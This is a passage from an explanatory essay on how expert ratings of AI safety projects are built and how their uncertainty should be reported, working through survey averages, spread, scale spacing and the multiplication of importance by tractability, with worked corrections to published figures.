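# Uncertainty in expert ratings of the impact of AI safety work, and how to report it

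## What an expert impact rating is and why AI safety relies on them

An expert impact rating is a number or grade that an expert gives to a project, an organisation or a research area for the good it does or would do. Foundations and research councils use these ratings in many fields. Funders of AI safety, the field that tries to prevent severe harm from artificial intelligence, depend on them more than most because they want to lower the chance of catastrophe, and nobody can directly observe that chance or measure how much one grant changed it. So funders, researchers and donors ask experts to score projects, and compare the scores to choose between them.

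A score is only as clear as its estimation target, which is the exact quantity it should express, including whose effect is being rated, what it is compared with, and by what date. "How good is this project?" doesn't specify a target. A more specific question is "By how many percentage points would another $1 million for this team lower the chance of an AI catastrophe before 2040, compared with the team not getting the money?" Nobody can answer that precisely, but different people's answers would at least be estimates of the same quantity.

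Experts may not be rating the same thing if the target is undefined. In the comments on *Results of an informal survey on AI grantmaking*, readers argued over what it would mean to improve policy by "5%". One commenter took it to mean improving the US government's competence on AI risk, which they thought was close to zero. They concluded that about 32 good explanatory videos would be enough, since 5% of a very small number is easy to achieve. The same commenter expected any clarification to change the estimates dramatically.

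### What a rating can be about

Impact is easy to confuse with other things that experts rate, such as research quality. A study can be careful, original and well written and still not reduce the risk, or even raise it. In *Expert Survey*, O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) asked specialists to rate 105 areas of technical research, and forecasting new capabilities as AI models grow came first. One respondent worried that such work could also advance capabilities with harmful uses, which could offset the safety benefit. Better research in the area would not resolve that concern.

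Importance, meaning how much solving a problem would matter, is also separate from tractability, meaning how far a given amount of effort would go towards solving it. In the same survey, respondents gave "access control and interface hardening" (securing the ways into an AI system) a mean of 4.75 out of 5 for importance and 2.75 for tractability. Retrieval-augmented pre-training, which grounds a model in verified information while it learns, got 2.6 for importance and 3.75 for tractability. A funder who saw only the importance ratings would rank these two areas in the opposite order from one who saw only the tractability ratings.

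Cost-effectiveness is the good done per dollar. It can favour a modest problem that is cheap to work on over a grave one that already has plenty of funding. One question in *Community polls on alignment controversies II*, a set of polls for people who follow AI safety research, has a footnote to clarify that it is about where the next dollar is best spent, not which area voters consider more important overall. Without the footnote, some voters would presumably have answered based on overall importance.

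The words "next dollar" matter because the marginal effect can differ greatly from the average. A commenter on *Expected ethical value of a career in AI safety* objected to a calculation that divided the whole research community's chance of averting disaster by the number of researchers, which gives the average researcher's share. If 500 researchers have much more than half the chance of success that 1,000 have, the second 500 add less than the first, and a newcomer adds less than the average.

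The total impact of a piece of work is everything that follows from it, while its counterfactual impact is the difference between what happens with the work and what would have happened without it. Suppose a grant pays for a monitoring tool that appears in 2027, and an AI company would have built the same tool in 2028. The tool's total impact may be large, but the grant's counterfactual impact is one year of earlier use. Readers of *The AI people have been right a lot* disagreed in this way about interpretability, the study of what goes on inside AI models. One side pointed to real progress in the field. The other side did not deny the progress but doubted that the AI safety community had caused it, since companies have commercial reasons to do the research themselves. Both sides could have given interpretability the same score for total impact and very different scores for counterfactual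 impact.

A funder usually needs to know the counterfactual impact at the margin, but many ratings measure something else, often because it is easier to ask about.

### Four forms of rating

The simplest form of impact rating is agreement on a 5-point scale. The expert reads a statement such as "this research would significantly reduce the risk" and chooses an answer from "Strongly Disagree" to "Strongly Agree", and the analyst codes the answer as a number from 1 to 5. O'Brien and colleagues used this form. Nine of their respondents rated the importance of oversight and monitoring of LLM agents (AI systems built on large language models that carry out tasks over many steps), and the mean rating was 4.67.

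Experts can also vote on whether a cause should get more or fewer resources. In February 2026 the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for people who work on threats to humanity's survival, asked attendees whether the community should put more or less into each of several risks "on the current margin". *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* reports the answers of the 59 attendees who agreed to publication, on a scale from −2 (much less) to +2 (much more). The mean was +0.78 for takeover by people using AI, for instance to set up a permanent authoritarian state, and −0.14 for takeover by AI systems whose goals conflict with ours. These votes concern changes from present spending, so someone who thinks a risk is enormous but already well funded can vote for no change or for less. The negative score therefore doesn't show that attendees consider the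 danger small. One commenter suspected that attendees had read the question in two ways, with some voting to grow everything and others dividing a fixed budget.

With relative values, the expert compares two items directly and gives the ratio as a range, for example that grant A did between 1 and 10 times as much good as grant B. In *An experiment eliciting relative estimates for Open Philanthropy’s 2018 AI safety grants*, Sempere (2022) collected such comparisons from six researchers for nine large grants. The ratios need no unit, and the width of the range shows how uncertain the expert is, which a ticked box does not show.

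Estimates in an absolute unit are the most ambitious. The unit in *Microdooms averted by working on AI safety* is the microdoom, a one-in-a-million probability of existential catastrophe, and the headline estimate is that one more person working on AI safety averts 49 of them. Three assumptions produce the number: 350 people work in the field now, the ideal number is 100,000, and going from nobody to the ideal would cut the risk by 20 percentage points. The *Microdooms* model also has returns diminish logarithmically, so that each doubling of the workforce is worth the same. The sum is then short:

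0.20 × (ln 351 − ln 350) ÷ ln 100,000 ≈ 0.00005, or about 50 in a million.

With a headcount of 1,100 instead of 350, the answer drops to about 16. The larger headcount comes from the career calculator in *What is the expected value of working on AI safety?*, which also needs a figure for how much the risk falls each time cumulative research effort doubles. The default is 5%, which a forum commenter suggested, and the article says that nobody has measured it. The calculator's estimate of how much the whole field lowers the risk of catastrophe can be 0.03 percentage points or 3, depending almost entirely on that figure. Using an absolute unit lets readers see which assumption to challenge, but it also makes an estimate look firmer than a rating on a 5-point scale.

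### Why ratings stand in for outcome data

Donors to global health can instead consult GiveWell, a charity evaluator that publishes estimates of what a donation achieves and can draw on studies of the programmes it recommends. In *Is There An AI Safety GiveWell?*, posted on the Effective Altruism Forum on 5 September 2025, Trazzi (2025) asked whether anyone does the same for AI safety charities. He wanted estimates, even rough ones, such as that $10 million to a named organisation would lower the risk of extinction from AI by 2035 by between 0.01% and 0.1%.

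Michael Dickens, who builds cost-effectiveness models, answered that there is no such evaluator, for two reasons. First, nobody can produce an estimate like that with anything near GiveWell's rigour. Second, somebody could produce a very rough one, but only by making up numbers for highly uncertain inputs. Readers would disagree widely about those inputs, and changing them would radically change the result. He added that hardly anyone had tried, apart from Sempere, who built some models in 2021. Dickens still thinks people should put more work into quantifying their beliefs.

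Claire Zabel, who worked on AI safety at the foundation Open Philanthropy and had earlier worked at GiveWell, argued that AI changes so fast that estimates go out of date, a problem that better modelling would not fix. A line of research can come into and go out of fashion within a few years, and a group that works with one political party can lose most of its expected value in an election. One study that GiveWell relies on took, as she understood it, eight years from start to publication, which is longer than most of the AI safety field has existed. An estimate that needs revising every few months is less useful to a donor than one that lasts. She also thought that fewer small and mid-sized donors would act on such estimates, and that any comparison with GiveWell's charities raises hard philosophical questions, such as how to value future people.

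Austin Chen of Manifund, a crowdfunding platform for charitable projects, explained why existing assessments stay private. The field is small and its members know one another, so they share impressions by word of mouth, and anyone who publishes a critical analysis of a colleague's organisation must be able to withstand criticism in return. He added that large funders also have little to gain from publishing their assessments. An employee of one such funder, Longview Philanthropy, confirmed in the thread that it uses cost-effectiveness estimates when it advises donors who give more than $100,000 a year.

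A few months earlier, Nottingham (2025) had tried the public version in *‘GiveWell for AI Safety’*, spending about 20 hours on the cost-effectiveness of donations to AI safety nonprofits. More than 50 organisations were too many to assess, so Nottingham sorted them by how each hopes to reduce risk and kept the 13 that work on making very advanced systems safe. Six of those were publicly seeking donations. This attempt to get beyond expert ratings ended with Nottingham "pretty unsure" how to rank the six and proposing to collect more expert opinion. Nottingham suggested that Manifund could show endorsements next to each funding appeal and let experts react anonymously with one click, choosing from verdicts such as "Right idea, wrong team".

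A week after Trazzi's question, Manifund published *How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?* (Abramovitch and Chen, 2025), which compared video channels by quality-adjusted viewer-minutes per dollar. Abramovitch and Chen chose video because its numbers were the easiest to get, and they said that technical research is harder to assess. Their measure counts attention, adjusted by a judgement of quality, but doesn't cover what that attention leads to, including any effect on risk. When a reader of Trazzi's thread asked in April 2026 whether Manifund had published anything yet, Chen pointed to this analysis and said no others were on the way.

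Expert ratings fill the gap that these attempts leave. They are cheap to collect, they cover research that has no viewing figures, and they draw on knowledge that experts have never written down. But Dickens's objection still applies. A person who gives a research area 4 out of 5 has also guessed at uncertain inputs, but without stating the guesses, so nobody can inspect or replace them. In the same thread, the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda suggested a partial solution, which is to state the assumptions or worldview first and then estimate what an extra million dollars would do if they hold. Few published ratings follow this format.

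### The survey by O'Brien and colleagues

The survey of 105 research areas is the most complete public set of such ratings, and most of the worked examples in later sections use its numbers. Its eight authors, three of whom belong to the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), published it on 27 May 2025.

The team first drew up the list of areas, which it grouped into 20 categories, from recent reviews of the field and from conversations with about 15 experts. It kept to technical work and left out governance. It then invited 515 researchers, chiefly the authors of papers that it had picked as examples for each area. Between 21 December 2024 and 4 March 2025, 53 of them completed at least one assessment, or about one in ten. Respondents chose the categories they knew and rated the areas within them. They could answer "Don't know" or skip an area. Together they made 546 assessments,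 which works out at 5.2 per area and about ten per respondent. (The paper prints the 5.2 as though it were a figure per respondent; the arithmetic fits areas.)

For each assessment, experts agreed or disagreed with two statements. The statement on importance was that solving the area's main problems and putting the solutions into practice would "significantly reduce the risk of severe harm" from AI, where severe harm means more than 100 deaths or more than $10 billion in economic damage. The statement on tractability was that about $10 million of extra funding for the area, spent over two years, would bring "significant, measurable advancements" on its underlying problems.

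Neither statement measures counterfactual impact at the margin. The importance statement is about complete success in an area and doesn't account for who else might achieve it. The tractability statement is about additional money, but it covers only progress on a research problem, not how much safer that progress makes anyone.

To rank the areas, the team averaged the ratings for each statement and multiplied the two averages. It called the product "promise", and the highest possible promise score is 25. The five areas at the top were these, with the number of people who rated each statement in the last column:

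| Research area | Promise score | Mean importance | Mean tractability | Raters (importance / tractability) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergence and task-specific scaling patterns | 21.25 | 5.00 | 4.25 | 3 / 4 |
| Evaluations for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks | 20.22 | 4.67 | 4.33 | 3 / 3 |
| Evaluating deception, scheming, situational awareness and persuasion | 20.19 | 4.75 | 4.25 | 4 / 4 |
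| Oversight and monitoring of LLM agents | 19.70 | 4.67 | 4.22 | 9 / 9 |
| Cyber evaluations | 19.13 | 4.50 | 4.25 | 4 / 4 |

Four of the five rest on three or four people.

The ranking covers 76 areas. The team dropped the other 29 because two or fewer people had rated them on one of the statements, so an area's absence from the ranking doesn't mean it was rated low. The dropped areas include every area under fairness, accountability, ethics, privacy and the safety of systems other than language models, as well as evaluations of whether AI can automate AI research.

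The paper also lists 15 areas as the most promising and requires each to average at least 4 on both statements, but two fall short on tractability. "Safety and emergent functionality in multi-agent interactions" averages 3.86, and "mechanistic understanding and limits of LLM reasoning" averages 3.5. Applying the stated rule to the published means also gives 15 areas, but replaces these two with "transparency, information asymmetries, and communication protocols" and "pluralistic value alignment". The published list is the 15 areas with the highest promise scores. The error is small, but a funder working down the list would want to know about it.

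O'Brien and colleagues ask readers to treat the results as directional and note that reasoning models had already raised new problems by the time the paper came out. Zabel's point about short-lived estimates also applies, since even the latest ratings were 19 months old by October 2026. On its summary page for the *Expert Survey*, IAPS nevertheless urges Congress and agencies such as the National Science Foundation to consider funding the most promising areas directly. Whether the ratings can support that recommendation depends partly on elementary statistics.

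### Averages, spread and two kinds of uncertainty

The average, or mean, of a set of ratings is their sum divided by their number, and it doesn't show how closely the raters agree. If four people answer 5, 4, 4 and 4, they mostly agree, and their average is 4.25. Four people who answer 5, 5, 5 and 2 have the same average, even though one of them disagrees strongly with the rest. Three of the top five areas have a tractability score of 4.25, each from four raters.

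The variance measures this spread. It is the sum of the squared distances between each rating and the average, divided by the number of ratings minus one. The first group has a variance of 0.25 and the second has a variance of 2.25. The standard deviation is the square root of the variance and is in the same units as the ratings, so it is 0.5 points for the first group and 1.5 points for the second. O'Brien and colleagues report variances for only 15 areas, which don't include any of the three that scored 4.25, so readers can't tell which of the two groups those three resemble.

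The standard error, by contrast, measures how far the average would typically vary if other raters of the same kind had answered. It equals the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of raters. Respondents to the Summit survey also estimated the probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. Their 59 answers had a mean of 34.1% and a standard deviation of 24.2 percentage points. The square root of 59 is about 7.7, so the standard error is about 3.2 points. Halving it would have required four times as many respondents.

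A 90% interval is a range that the person giving it thinks has a 90% chance of containing the true value. For an average of many answers, a common method is to go 1.64 standard errors to either side, which here gives roughly 29% to 39%. The true value here is the average opinion of people like those at the Summit, not the risk itself. If the whole group's estimates lean too high or too low, perhaps because people who worry about AI are more likely to attend such meetings, adding more people like them will narrow the interval around the wrong number.

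The interval also doesn't show how much the attendees disagree. Their answers ranged from 5% to 95%, with the middle half between 14% and 50%. The average of a deeply divided group can have a very small standard error if there are enough respondents.

Disagreement among respondents differs from each respondent's own uncertainty. A respondent who ticks "Agree" may be nearly sure or may be guessing, and the survey records a 4 either way. All three people who rated the importance of the top-ranked area ticked "Strongly Agree", so the variance of their ratings is zero, but each of them may still have had serious doubts.

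Readers of the Summit survey discussed this difference when comparing forecasts. Half of the attendees placed the year by which artificial general intelligence is as likely as not between 2031 and 2036. A commenter compared this five-year range with the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo's range for the arrival of superintelligence, which ran from 2027 at his 10th percentile to 2195 at his 90th. Another reader objected that Kokotajlo's range describes one person's beliefs, while the survey's range describes the spread of many people's midpoints. The forecasts also concern different events, but the objection would hold even if the events were the same. Fifty-nine people could each consider anything from 2027 to 2195 possible and still give midpoints within a few years of one another. A funder who mistook that narrow spread for the experts' uncertainty would plan with far too much confidence.

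## How the question and the scale shape the score

Experts' ratings can differ because the experts disagree, but the same person can also rate a project differently if the question takes a different form. Sempere tested this by asking the same people, in several ways, about the nine grants of more than $10,000 that Open Philanthropy made in 2018 to reduce risk from AI. They included $100,000 for the research group AI Impacts and $1,145,000 for safety research at UC Berkeley.

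### One person, two methods

Sempere chose six researchers whose judgement he trusted and who already knew something about the grants. He asked them for "the probability distribution of the relative ex-post counterfactual values" of the nine. Each term in this estimation target has a purpose:

- Participants gave ranges, and a range such as "1 to 10" stood for a 90% interval. Sempere read it as a lognormal distribution, which is a bell curve on a scale where each step multiplies the value.
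- The values were relative, so participants compared grants with each other.
- "Ex-post" means after the fact, when some of the results were known.
- The values were counterfactual and belonged to the grants, not the projects, since some projects could have found money elsewhere.

The first method was pairwise comparison. An app showed two grants at a time, and the participant entered how many times more valuable one was than the other. These answers can contradict each other. For example, someone might rate A at twice B and B at twice C, but A at only three times C rather than four. Software worked out one set of values from all the answers.

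In the second method, participants built a tree of estimates. They compared each grant with a reference grant of the same type, such as AI governance, and then compared the reference grants with one year of work by Paul Christiano, a well-known alignment researcher. One participant also tied the tree to an absolute unit by guessing that a year of Christiano's work lowers existential risk by 0.03%. Each comparison adds uncertainty. If a grant is worth 1 to 10 times its reference grant, and the reference grant is worth 1 to 10 years of Christiano's work, the grant is worth roughly 2 to 51 years of his work (assuming the two errors are independent).

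Five participants used both methods, which gave 45 pairs of intervals. In 19 of those pairs, the two intervals didn't overlap, which Sempere wrote surprised him very much. One participant had six of these mismatches in nine grants, and another had only one. Four of the five participants gave intervals that didn't overlap for a $100,000 grant for machine learning security at Stanford.

Even careful people's 90% intervals should miss the true value one time in ten, and when two intervals don't overlap, at least one of them has missed. So if both methods produced well-calibrated 90% intervals for the same quantity, the intervals would fail to overlap in at most 20% of cases, or 9 of the 45. They failed to overlap in more than twice that many.

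Either the intervals were too narrow or the two methods measured different quantities. Sempere thinks the intervals were generally too narrow, but he also admits that he couldn't remember making clear whether participants should estimate a grant's value or its expected value. Suppose a grant has a 10% chance of being worth 100 units and is otherwise worth nothing. Its expected value is 10, and someone sure of those odds could give a range of 9 to 11 for it, but their range for the actual value would have to run from 0 to 100. Both ranges would be correct, but a reader who saw only the numbers would mistake the narrower one for overconfidence.

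### Agreement after an hour's discussion

After seeing their two sets of estimates side by side, participants gave a single best guess for each grant. About a month later, Sempere held a one-hour discussion of the grants and the participants' disagreements. Participants then estimated again, this time by dividing about 100 units of value among the nine grants. Some found this less painful than comparing pairs.

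The new estimates were much closer together. For the grant to research on the global politics of AI at Oxford by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), all six intervals contain the values from 48 to 54. But wide intervals overlap easily, and the widest, from 0.1 to 1,000, would overlap with almost any answer. The narrowest, from 48 to 90, barely overlaps with another that ran from −16 to 54. The person who gave the first of these was confident that the grant did a great deal of good, while the person who gave the second thought that it might have done harm.

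Sempere suggests that participants may have agreed because they learned what the others knew and rationally changed their minds, or because they gave in to social pressure and groupthink. He adds that some deference would be useful if the group correctly identified who knew most about each grant and deferred to that person. He treats the agreement as weak evidence that the estimates are accurate. A participant commented afterwards that the agreement came mostly from people using common sense as they moved points between grants, and little from the pairwise comparisons.

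A third possible cause is the briefing on the grants that Sempere gave everyone before the exercise, which included some of his own opinions. Some participants said they had paid little attention to those opinions, while others found them useful. People who rely on the same briefing will tend to agree whether or not it is right. Sempere proposed having a separate group, or one person with good judgement, estimate the same grants independently, which could tell these explanations apart. Without such a test, a funder shouldn't treat the six final estimates as six separate pieces of evidence.

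### The GovAI estimate, step by step

Sempere also assessed GovAI by writing out one path by which the centre could prevent a catastrophe and putting a number on each step, rather than by comparing its grant with others. He quickly estimated a 12% chance that someone builds artificial general intelligence (AGI) before 2030, a 30% chance that it is built in Britain if they do, and a 90% chance that DeepMind is the builder if it is built there. He then assumed a 50% chance that the outcome would be good without GovAI and a 55% chance with it.

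He reports the result as a 0.081% reduction in existential risk. The steps give a different answer:

0.12 × 0.3 × 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.00162, or 0.162%.

The published figure is exactly half of this, probably because it was also multiplied by the initial 50%, which the rise from 50% to 55% already takes into account.

Sempere next replaced the single numbers with ranges and reported a mean of 0.52%, 6.4 times his first figure. He considered a difference of that size unsurprising. Correcting the slip over the factor of one half still leaves a 3.2-fold difference unexplained.

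The rest of the gap seems to come from a second mistake. The table shows the mean of each range, calculated by treating the range as the 90% interval of a lognormal distribution cut off at 100%, as in his posted code.

| Step | Single number | Range | Mean of the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI before 2030 | 12% | 1% to 30% | 9.0% |
| In Britain, if so | 30% | 10% to 50% | 25% |
| By DeepMind, if so | 90% | 80% to 100% | 89% |
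| Improvement due to GovAI | 5 points | 0.1 to 10 points | 2.6 points |
| Product | 0.162% | | 0.052% |

The product of the means is 0.052%, a tenth of the published 0.52%, which suggests a misplaced decimal point. Even the midpoints of the four ranges multiply to only 0.21%. With both corrections, the estimate from ranges is about a third of the estimate from single numbers. In the published figures, it was six times higher than the estimate from single numbers.

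That drop happened because the ranges have lower means than the numbers they replaced, not because they are distributions. When the steps are independent, the mean of the product equals the product of the means, so replacing each number with a range around the same mean leaves the result unchanged. The biggest change was in the last step, where Sempere noted in his code that he changed his mind while writing the range.

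The ranges imply a 90% interval from about 0.0006% to 0.2%, with a median near 0.011%. The mean is almost five times the median because a small chance of a large effect pulls it up. A funder who wants to maximise expected benefit should use the mean, though the grant will probably achieve less than that.

Sempere's conclusion that GovAI was an outstanding opportunity holds despite these errors. He valued the risk reduction at $7.2 billion to $72 billion, using another writer's estimate that a reduction of 0.01% is worth $100 million to $1 billion. (For this step he used 0.72%, which matches neither of his earlier figures.) At 0.052%, the value would be about 14 times lower, at $520 million to $5.2 billion, but still more than 1,000 times the grant of $429,770.

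It depends far more on the five-point improvement. Sempere based that number mostly on one promising sign, that Allan Dafoe of GovAI had become head of long-term strategy and governance at DeepMind. He called the method very crude and could imagine a better estimate falling anywhere from under 0.5% to over 5%. A reader of his draft thought the calculation too optimistic and objected that it left out GovAI's most likely contribution, building up the field of AI governance. The calculation also counts no benefit from GovAI if anyone other than DeepMind builds AGI, or if DeepMind builds it after 2030.

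Still, readers can see all of this because Sempere published his inputs. Published inputs also let someone find an error in the career calculator in *What is the expected value of working on AI safety?*. The calculator had used a 0.75% chance of AI catastrophe and attributed the figure to the forecasting group Samotsvety. A member of the group pointed out that its actual estimate, from 2022, was 25%, which is higher by a factor of 33, and the author posted a correction on 18 May 2026.

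### How far apart absolute estimates can be

Estimates can disagree even when their inputs are explicit. *Estimates of the expected utility gain of AI safety research*, posted on the forum LessWrong in April 2026, gives two estimates by the same person of how many years of human life one AI safety researcher saves. The first is deliberately low. It counts only people alive today, with extinction 30 years away, and gives the whole field a 1% chance of cutting the risk by 1% over 20 years. Divided among 10,000 researchers, the total is 830 years of life each, or about 40 per year of work.

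The second estimate is the author's best guess. It assumes extinction is only ten years away, counts people not yet born, and gives the field a 50% chance of cutting the risk by 5% within five years. With 2,500 researchers, each saves 5 million years of life, or a million per year of work. By this estimate a researcher saves one life every five minutes, compared with one a year in the low estimate.

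The two differ by a factor of about 24,000 per year of work. A factor of 6 comes from the number of life-years at stake, 4 from the number of researchers, and another 4 from the number of years they have. The remaining factor of 250 comes from the assumed chance and size of the field's success, which nobody has measured.

Even this factor understates the author's uncertainty, since it covers only the range from a low estimate to a central one. The author also planned a high estimate, in which everyone lives until the heat death of the universe, but dropped it because the number was too large for a calculator. None of the scenarios allows for harm, though in the comments the author expected that some people's work does more harm than good and noted that everyone seems to disagree about whose.

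### What a 5-point scale cannot express

A 5-point scale hides nearly all of the spread in the value that raters assign to grants. Before the discussion, one of Sempere's participants gave a best guess that the GovAI grant accounted for 71% of the total value of all nine grants, and the next grant for 21.2%. The other seven shared the remaining 7.8%, an average of about 1.1% each, so by this estimate the best grant was worth at least about 64 times as much as the worst. Sempere found the same pattern among many participants, who put most of the value in one grant and thought a tail of others was nearly worthless.

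Promise scores can't show such a difference, since they can only run from 1 to 25. In the survey by O'Brien and colleagues, they ranged only from 4.67 to 21.25, a ratio of 4.6 to 1. Respondents had no way to indicate whether the top area was four times or four thousand times as good a use of money as the bottom one, though readers might infer from the scores that it was four or five times as good.

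An agreement scale loses much of the information at its top end. An expert who thinks solving a problem would cut the risk of severe harm by 10% might strongly agree that this is a significant reduction. Another who thinks it would cut the risk by 90% would also strongly agree, and both answers are recorded as a 5. The scale also mixes the size of an effect with confidence in it, since an expert could choose "Agree" when sure of a moderate effect or when unsure of a large one.

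The scale has no zero or negative values. The lowest answer on importance, scored 1, is strong disagreement that solving the problem would significantly reduce risk. Research that would achieve nothing and research that would make things worse both get this score, which still adds to an average as if it were a small benefit. Respondents could describe possible harms in free-text boxes, but the promise score doesn't include these comments.

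Asking for ratios does not completely solve the problem of harm. Sempere's participants could enter negative values, but he had planned to combine their answers with the geometric mean, which multiplies the numbers and takes a root, and this doesn't work when some of them are negative. He reported that this "wrought havoc" with his combined estimates, particularly for grants that participants sometimes rated positive and sometimes negative.

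The 5-point scale also has advantages. O'Brien and colleagues told respondents to allow about ten minutes for each category of three to seven research areas. Sempere's participants each spent two to three hours on nine grants, and he estimated the total time, including his own, at 2.6 to 4.9 hours per grant. Since nearly half of the paired intervals from Sempere's participants contradicted each other, a finer scale might mostly have recorded noise. A coarse rating can be good enough for a first sort, such as deciding which 20 of 105 areas deserve a closer look. It is much less suited to deciding how much money each of the 20 should get, because that depends on the size of the differences.

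### When the spacing of the answers matters

An analyst who codes the answers from 1 to 5 assumes that the step from "Neutral" to "Agree" is as large as the step from "Agree" to "Strongly Agree". The respondents only chose between ordered words and didn't say how far apart they were.

Suppose four experts rate project X and four rate project Y:

| Project | Answers | Average with codes 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | Average with codes 1, 2, 3, 4, 6 |
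|---|---|---|---|
| X | Strongly Agree, Strongly Agree, Disagree, Disagree | 3.50 | 4.00 |
| Y | Agree, Agree, Agree, Neutral | 3.75 | 3.75 |

If the steps between answers are equal, Y scores higher. If the last step is twice as large as the others, X scores higher, although nobody has changed an answer. A larger last step matches how people use the scale when they save "Strongly Agree" for exceptional cases.

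*The Sad Truth about Happiness Scales* (Bond and Lang, 2019) makes a stronger version of this argument about happiness surveys. Each answer covers a range of feelings, so the true distribution within each category is also unknown. Researchers often assume that happiness follows a bell curve in each group and compare the means. Unless the two curves have exactly the same spread, stretching one end of the scale far enough will reverse the order of the means.

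In a draft of their paper, Bond and Lang (2016) give an example in which 20% of people in group A are very happy, 60% are pretty happy and 20% are not too happy, while the figures for group B are 28%, 53% and 19%. Group B looks happier, with more people at the top and fewer at the bottom, and a fitted bell curve also gives it the higher mean. But its curve is wider, and the unhappiest 13% or so of group B are less happy than their counterparts in group A. If differences among the unhappiest people are given enough weight, group A has the higher mean. Bond and Lang say the argument applies to any ordered scale that divides something continuous into a few categories, such as ratings of pain or grades for restaurant cleanliness. Ratings of impact also use this kind of scale.

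The main reply is that such reversals need strongly uneven spacing, and people don't use scales that way. Kaiser and Vendrik (2020), in *How Threatening Are Transformations of Happiness Scales to Subjective Wellbeing Research*, give a simple test for whether respacing the categories can reverse a ranking. If, for every category, one group's share of answers at or above it is at least as large as the other's, no respacing can put that group behind. Bond and Lang's group B passes this test, so reversing that result requires assumptions about differences within categories, and Kaiser and Vendrik consider such assumptions highly speculative. In the survey by O'Brien and colleagues, no respacing can put another area above the top-ranked one on importance, because all its importance ratings were "Strongly Agree".

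If the test fails, spacing the answers unevenly enough can reverse the order. Kaiser and Vendrik analyse American data in which average happiness fell slightly as incomes rose. The fall becomes a rise only if the step from "not too happy" to "pretty happy" is more than 2.11 times as large as the step from "pretty happy" to "very happy". No spacing makes the rise statistically significant. They argue from earlier experiments that people treat the steps as roughly equal, though less so on scales with only three answers.

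In *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2025, updated June 2026), Kaiser and Lepinteur measured how evenly people space the points on a rating scale. They asked 1,127 people in the United States and Britain to use sliders to place the points of a 0 to 10 life satisfaction scale along a line. Their index of unevenness is the standard deviation of the steps between points divided by the largest standard deviation possible. It is 0 when all steps are equal and 1 when a single step takes up the whole scale. Among people who passed checks on attention and understanding, the adjusted average was 0.174, so most people's spacing was only mildly uneven.

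They then recomputed more than 40,000 published estimates from more than 80 papers. Plausible spacing between answers could reverse the sign of about 25% of the results in leading economics journals, compared with about 60% if only the order of the answers counts. Highly precise results were much harder to reverse. The reply to Bond and Lang is therefore largely right, but mildly uneven spacing could still reverse a sizeable minority of findings.

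Expert ratings of AI safety work lack that precision, since many of the averages come from three or four people. In the example above, the coding that puts X ahead has an unevenness of 0.2. Making the last step 1.5 times as large as the others, an unevenness of only 0.11, is enough to produce a tie. Both values are close to what Kaiser and Lepinteur found among ordinary respondents. They also found that differences in people's spacing are mostly personal. These differences would partly cancel out in a large group, but four raters are too few for that. However, Kaiser and Lepinteur's figures come from a longer, numbered scale, and nobody seems to have repeated the exercise with experts on an agreement scale.

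Two projects are most likely to change places when their averages are close and raters disagree about one much more than the other. An analyst can check this in minutes by recoding the answers as 1, 2, 3, 4, 6 and then as 0, 2, 3, 4, 5 to see which pairs switch. Claims about ratios need even more caution. Kaiser and Lepinteur found that the relative size of two effects, such as those of unemployment and income on wellbeing, could change substantially under plausible spacings of the answers, even when the direction of each effect was robust.

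### Multiplying importance by tractability

O'Brien and colleagues multiply the two averages because they think an area must do well on both to deserve priority. The idea is sound. If solving a problem would cut the risk by 10 percentage points, and a grant would get 1% of the way to a solution, the grant would cut the risk by about 0.1 points, assuming benefits grow in proportion to progress.

But agreement ratings are not amounts, so multiplying them can put areas in the wrong order. Suppose the area just described gets a 5 for importance and a 2 for tractability, for a product of 10. In a second area, a full solution would cut the risk by 1 point, and the grant would achieve 20% of that, or 0.2 points. This area gets a 4 on both ratings, for a product of 16, so the scores put the two areas in the right order. Now suppose solving the first problem would cut the risk by 30 points instead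 of 10. The grant there would then be worth 0.3 points, making it the better choice, but its score would still be 10 because its importance rating was already at the maximum.

Multiplication also makes the choice of codes matter in a new way. Coding the answers from 0 to 4 instead of 1 to 5 subtracts 1 from every average and can't change the order of the averages. It can change the order of their products. Three areas next to each other in the published ranking show this, with a simple sum of the two averages for comparison:

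| Research area | Mean importance | Mean tractability | Product, codes 1 to 5 | Product, codes 0 to 4 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanistic understanding and limits of LLM reasoning | 5.00 | 3.50 | 17.50 | 10.00 | 8.50 |
| Validating and applying interpretability methods | 4.38 | 4.00 | 17.50 | 10.13 | 8.38 |
| Evaluation methodology and metrics | 4.14 | 4.20 | 17.40 | 10.06 | 8.34 |

The first area ties for the lead among the three when the codes run from 1 to 5, comes last when they run from 0 to 4, and is clearly first when the averages are added instead of multiplied. Multiplying penalises areas with one high and one low average, and the penalty grows when the codes start at 0. If the aim is to fund only areas that do well on both importance and tractability, the usual 1 to 5 codes enforce it weakly, since a perfect 5 for importance can make up for a 3.5 for tractability. A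 minimum score on each would be more direct.

These choices make little difference at the top of the ranking. The same areas fill the first 15 places with either set of codes or with a sum, apart from a tie for 15th place that is already in the published scores. The tie is between "control mechanisms for untrusted models", which made the published list, and "transparency, information asymmetries, and communication protocols", which didn't. Both average 4.00 for importance and 4.25 for tractability.

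Lopsided areas further down the ranking move more. "Access control and interface hardening" is 44th as published, but would be 48th with codes from 0 to 4 and tied for 36th with a sum. The ratios change even more than the ranks. With the 0 to 4 codes, the top area is 9.8 times as promising as the bottom one, up from 4.6 times, so neither ratio is a sound basis for dividing a funder's budget.

The order of averaging and multiplying also affects the score. Averaging first discards the information about which expert gave which ratings. Suppose one expert gives an area 5 for both importance and tractability, and another gives it 1 for both. Both averages are 3, so the promise score is 9. If one expert instead gives 5 and 1 and the other gives 1 and 5, the score is still 9. But in the first case one expert thinks the area is very promising, and in the second neither does. Multiplying each expert's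 ratings before averaging gives 13 in the first case and 5 in the second.

That calculation needs both ratings from each person, but the survey doesn't always have them. Three people rated the importance of the top-ranked area and four rated its tractability, so at least one of the four gave no rating for importance. Since O'Brien and colleagues published averages rather than individual answers, readers can't tell which kind of 9 an area has.

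## How the score depends on who is asked

If four experts give an interpretability project an average of 4.5 out of 5, that average can mislead for three reasons. The sample is small, so another four experts might have answered differently by chance. The original four might be unrepresentative, for example because they all work on interpretability and think better of it than colleagues in other fields do. Or they might all rely on the same mistaken assumption, such as that AI companies will use whatever tools the project produces.

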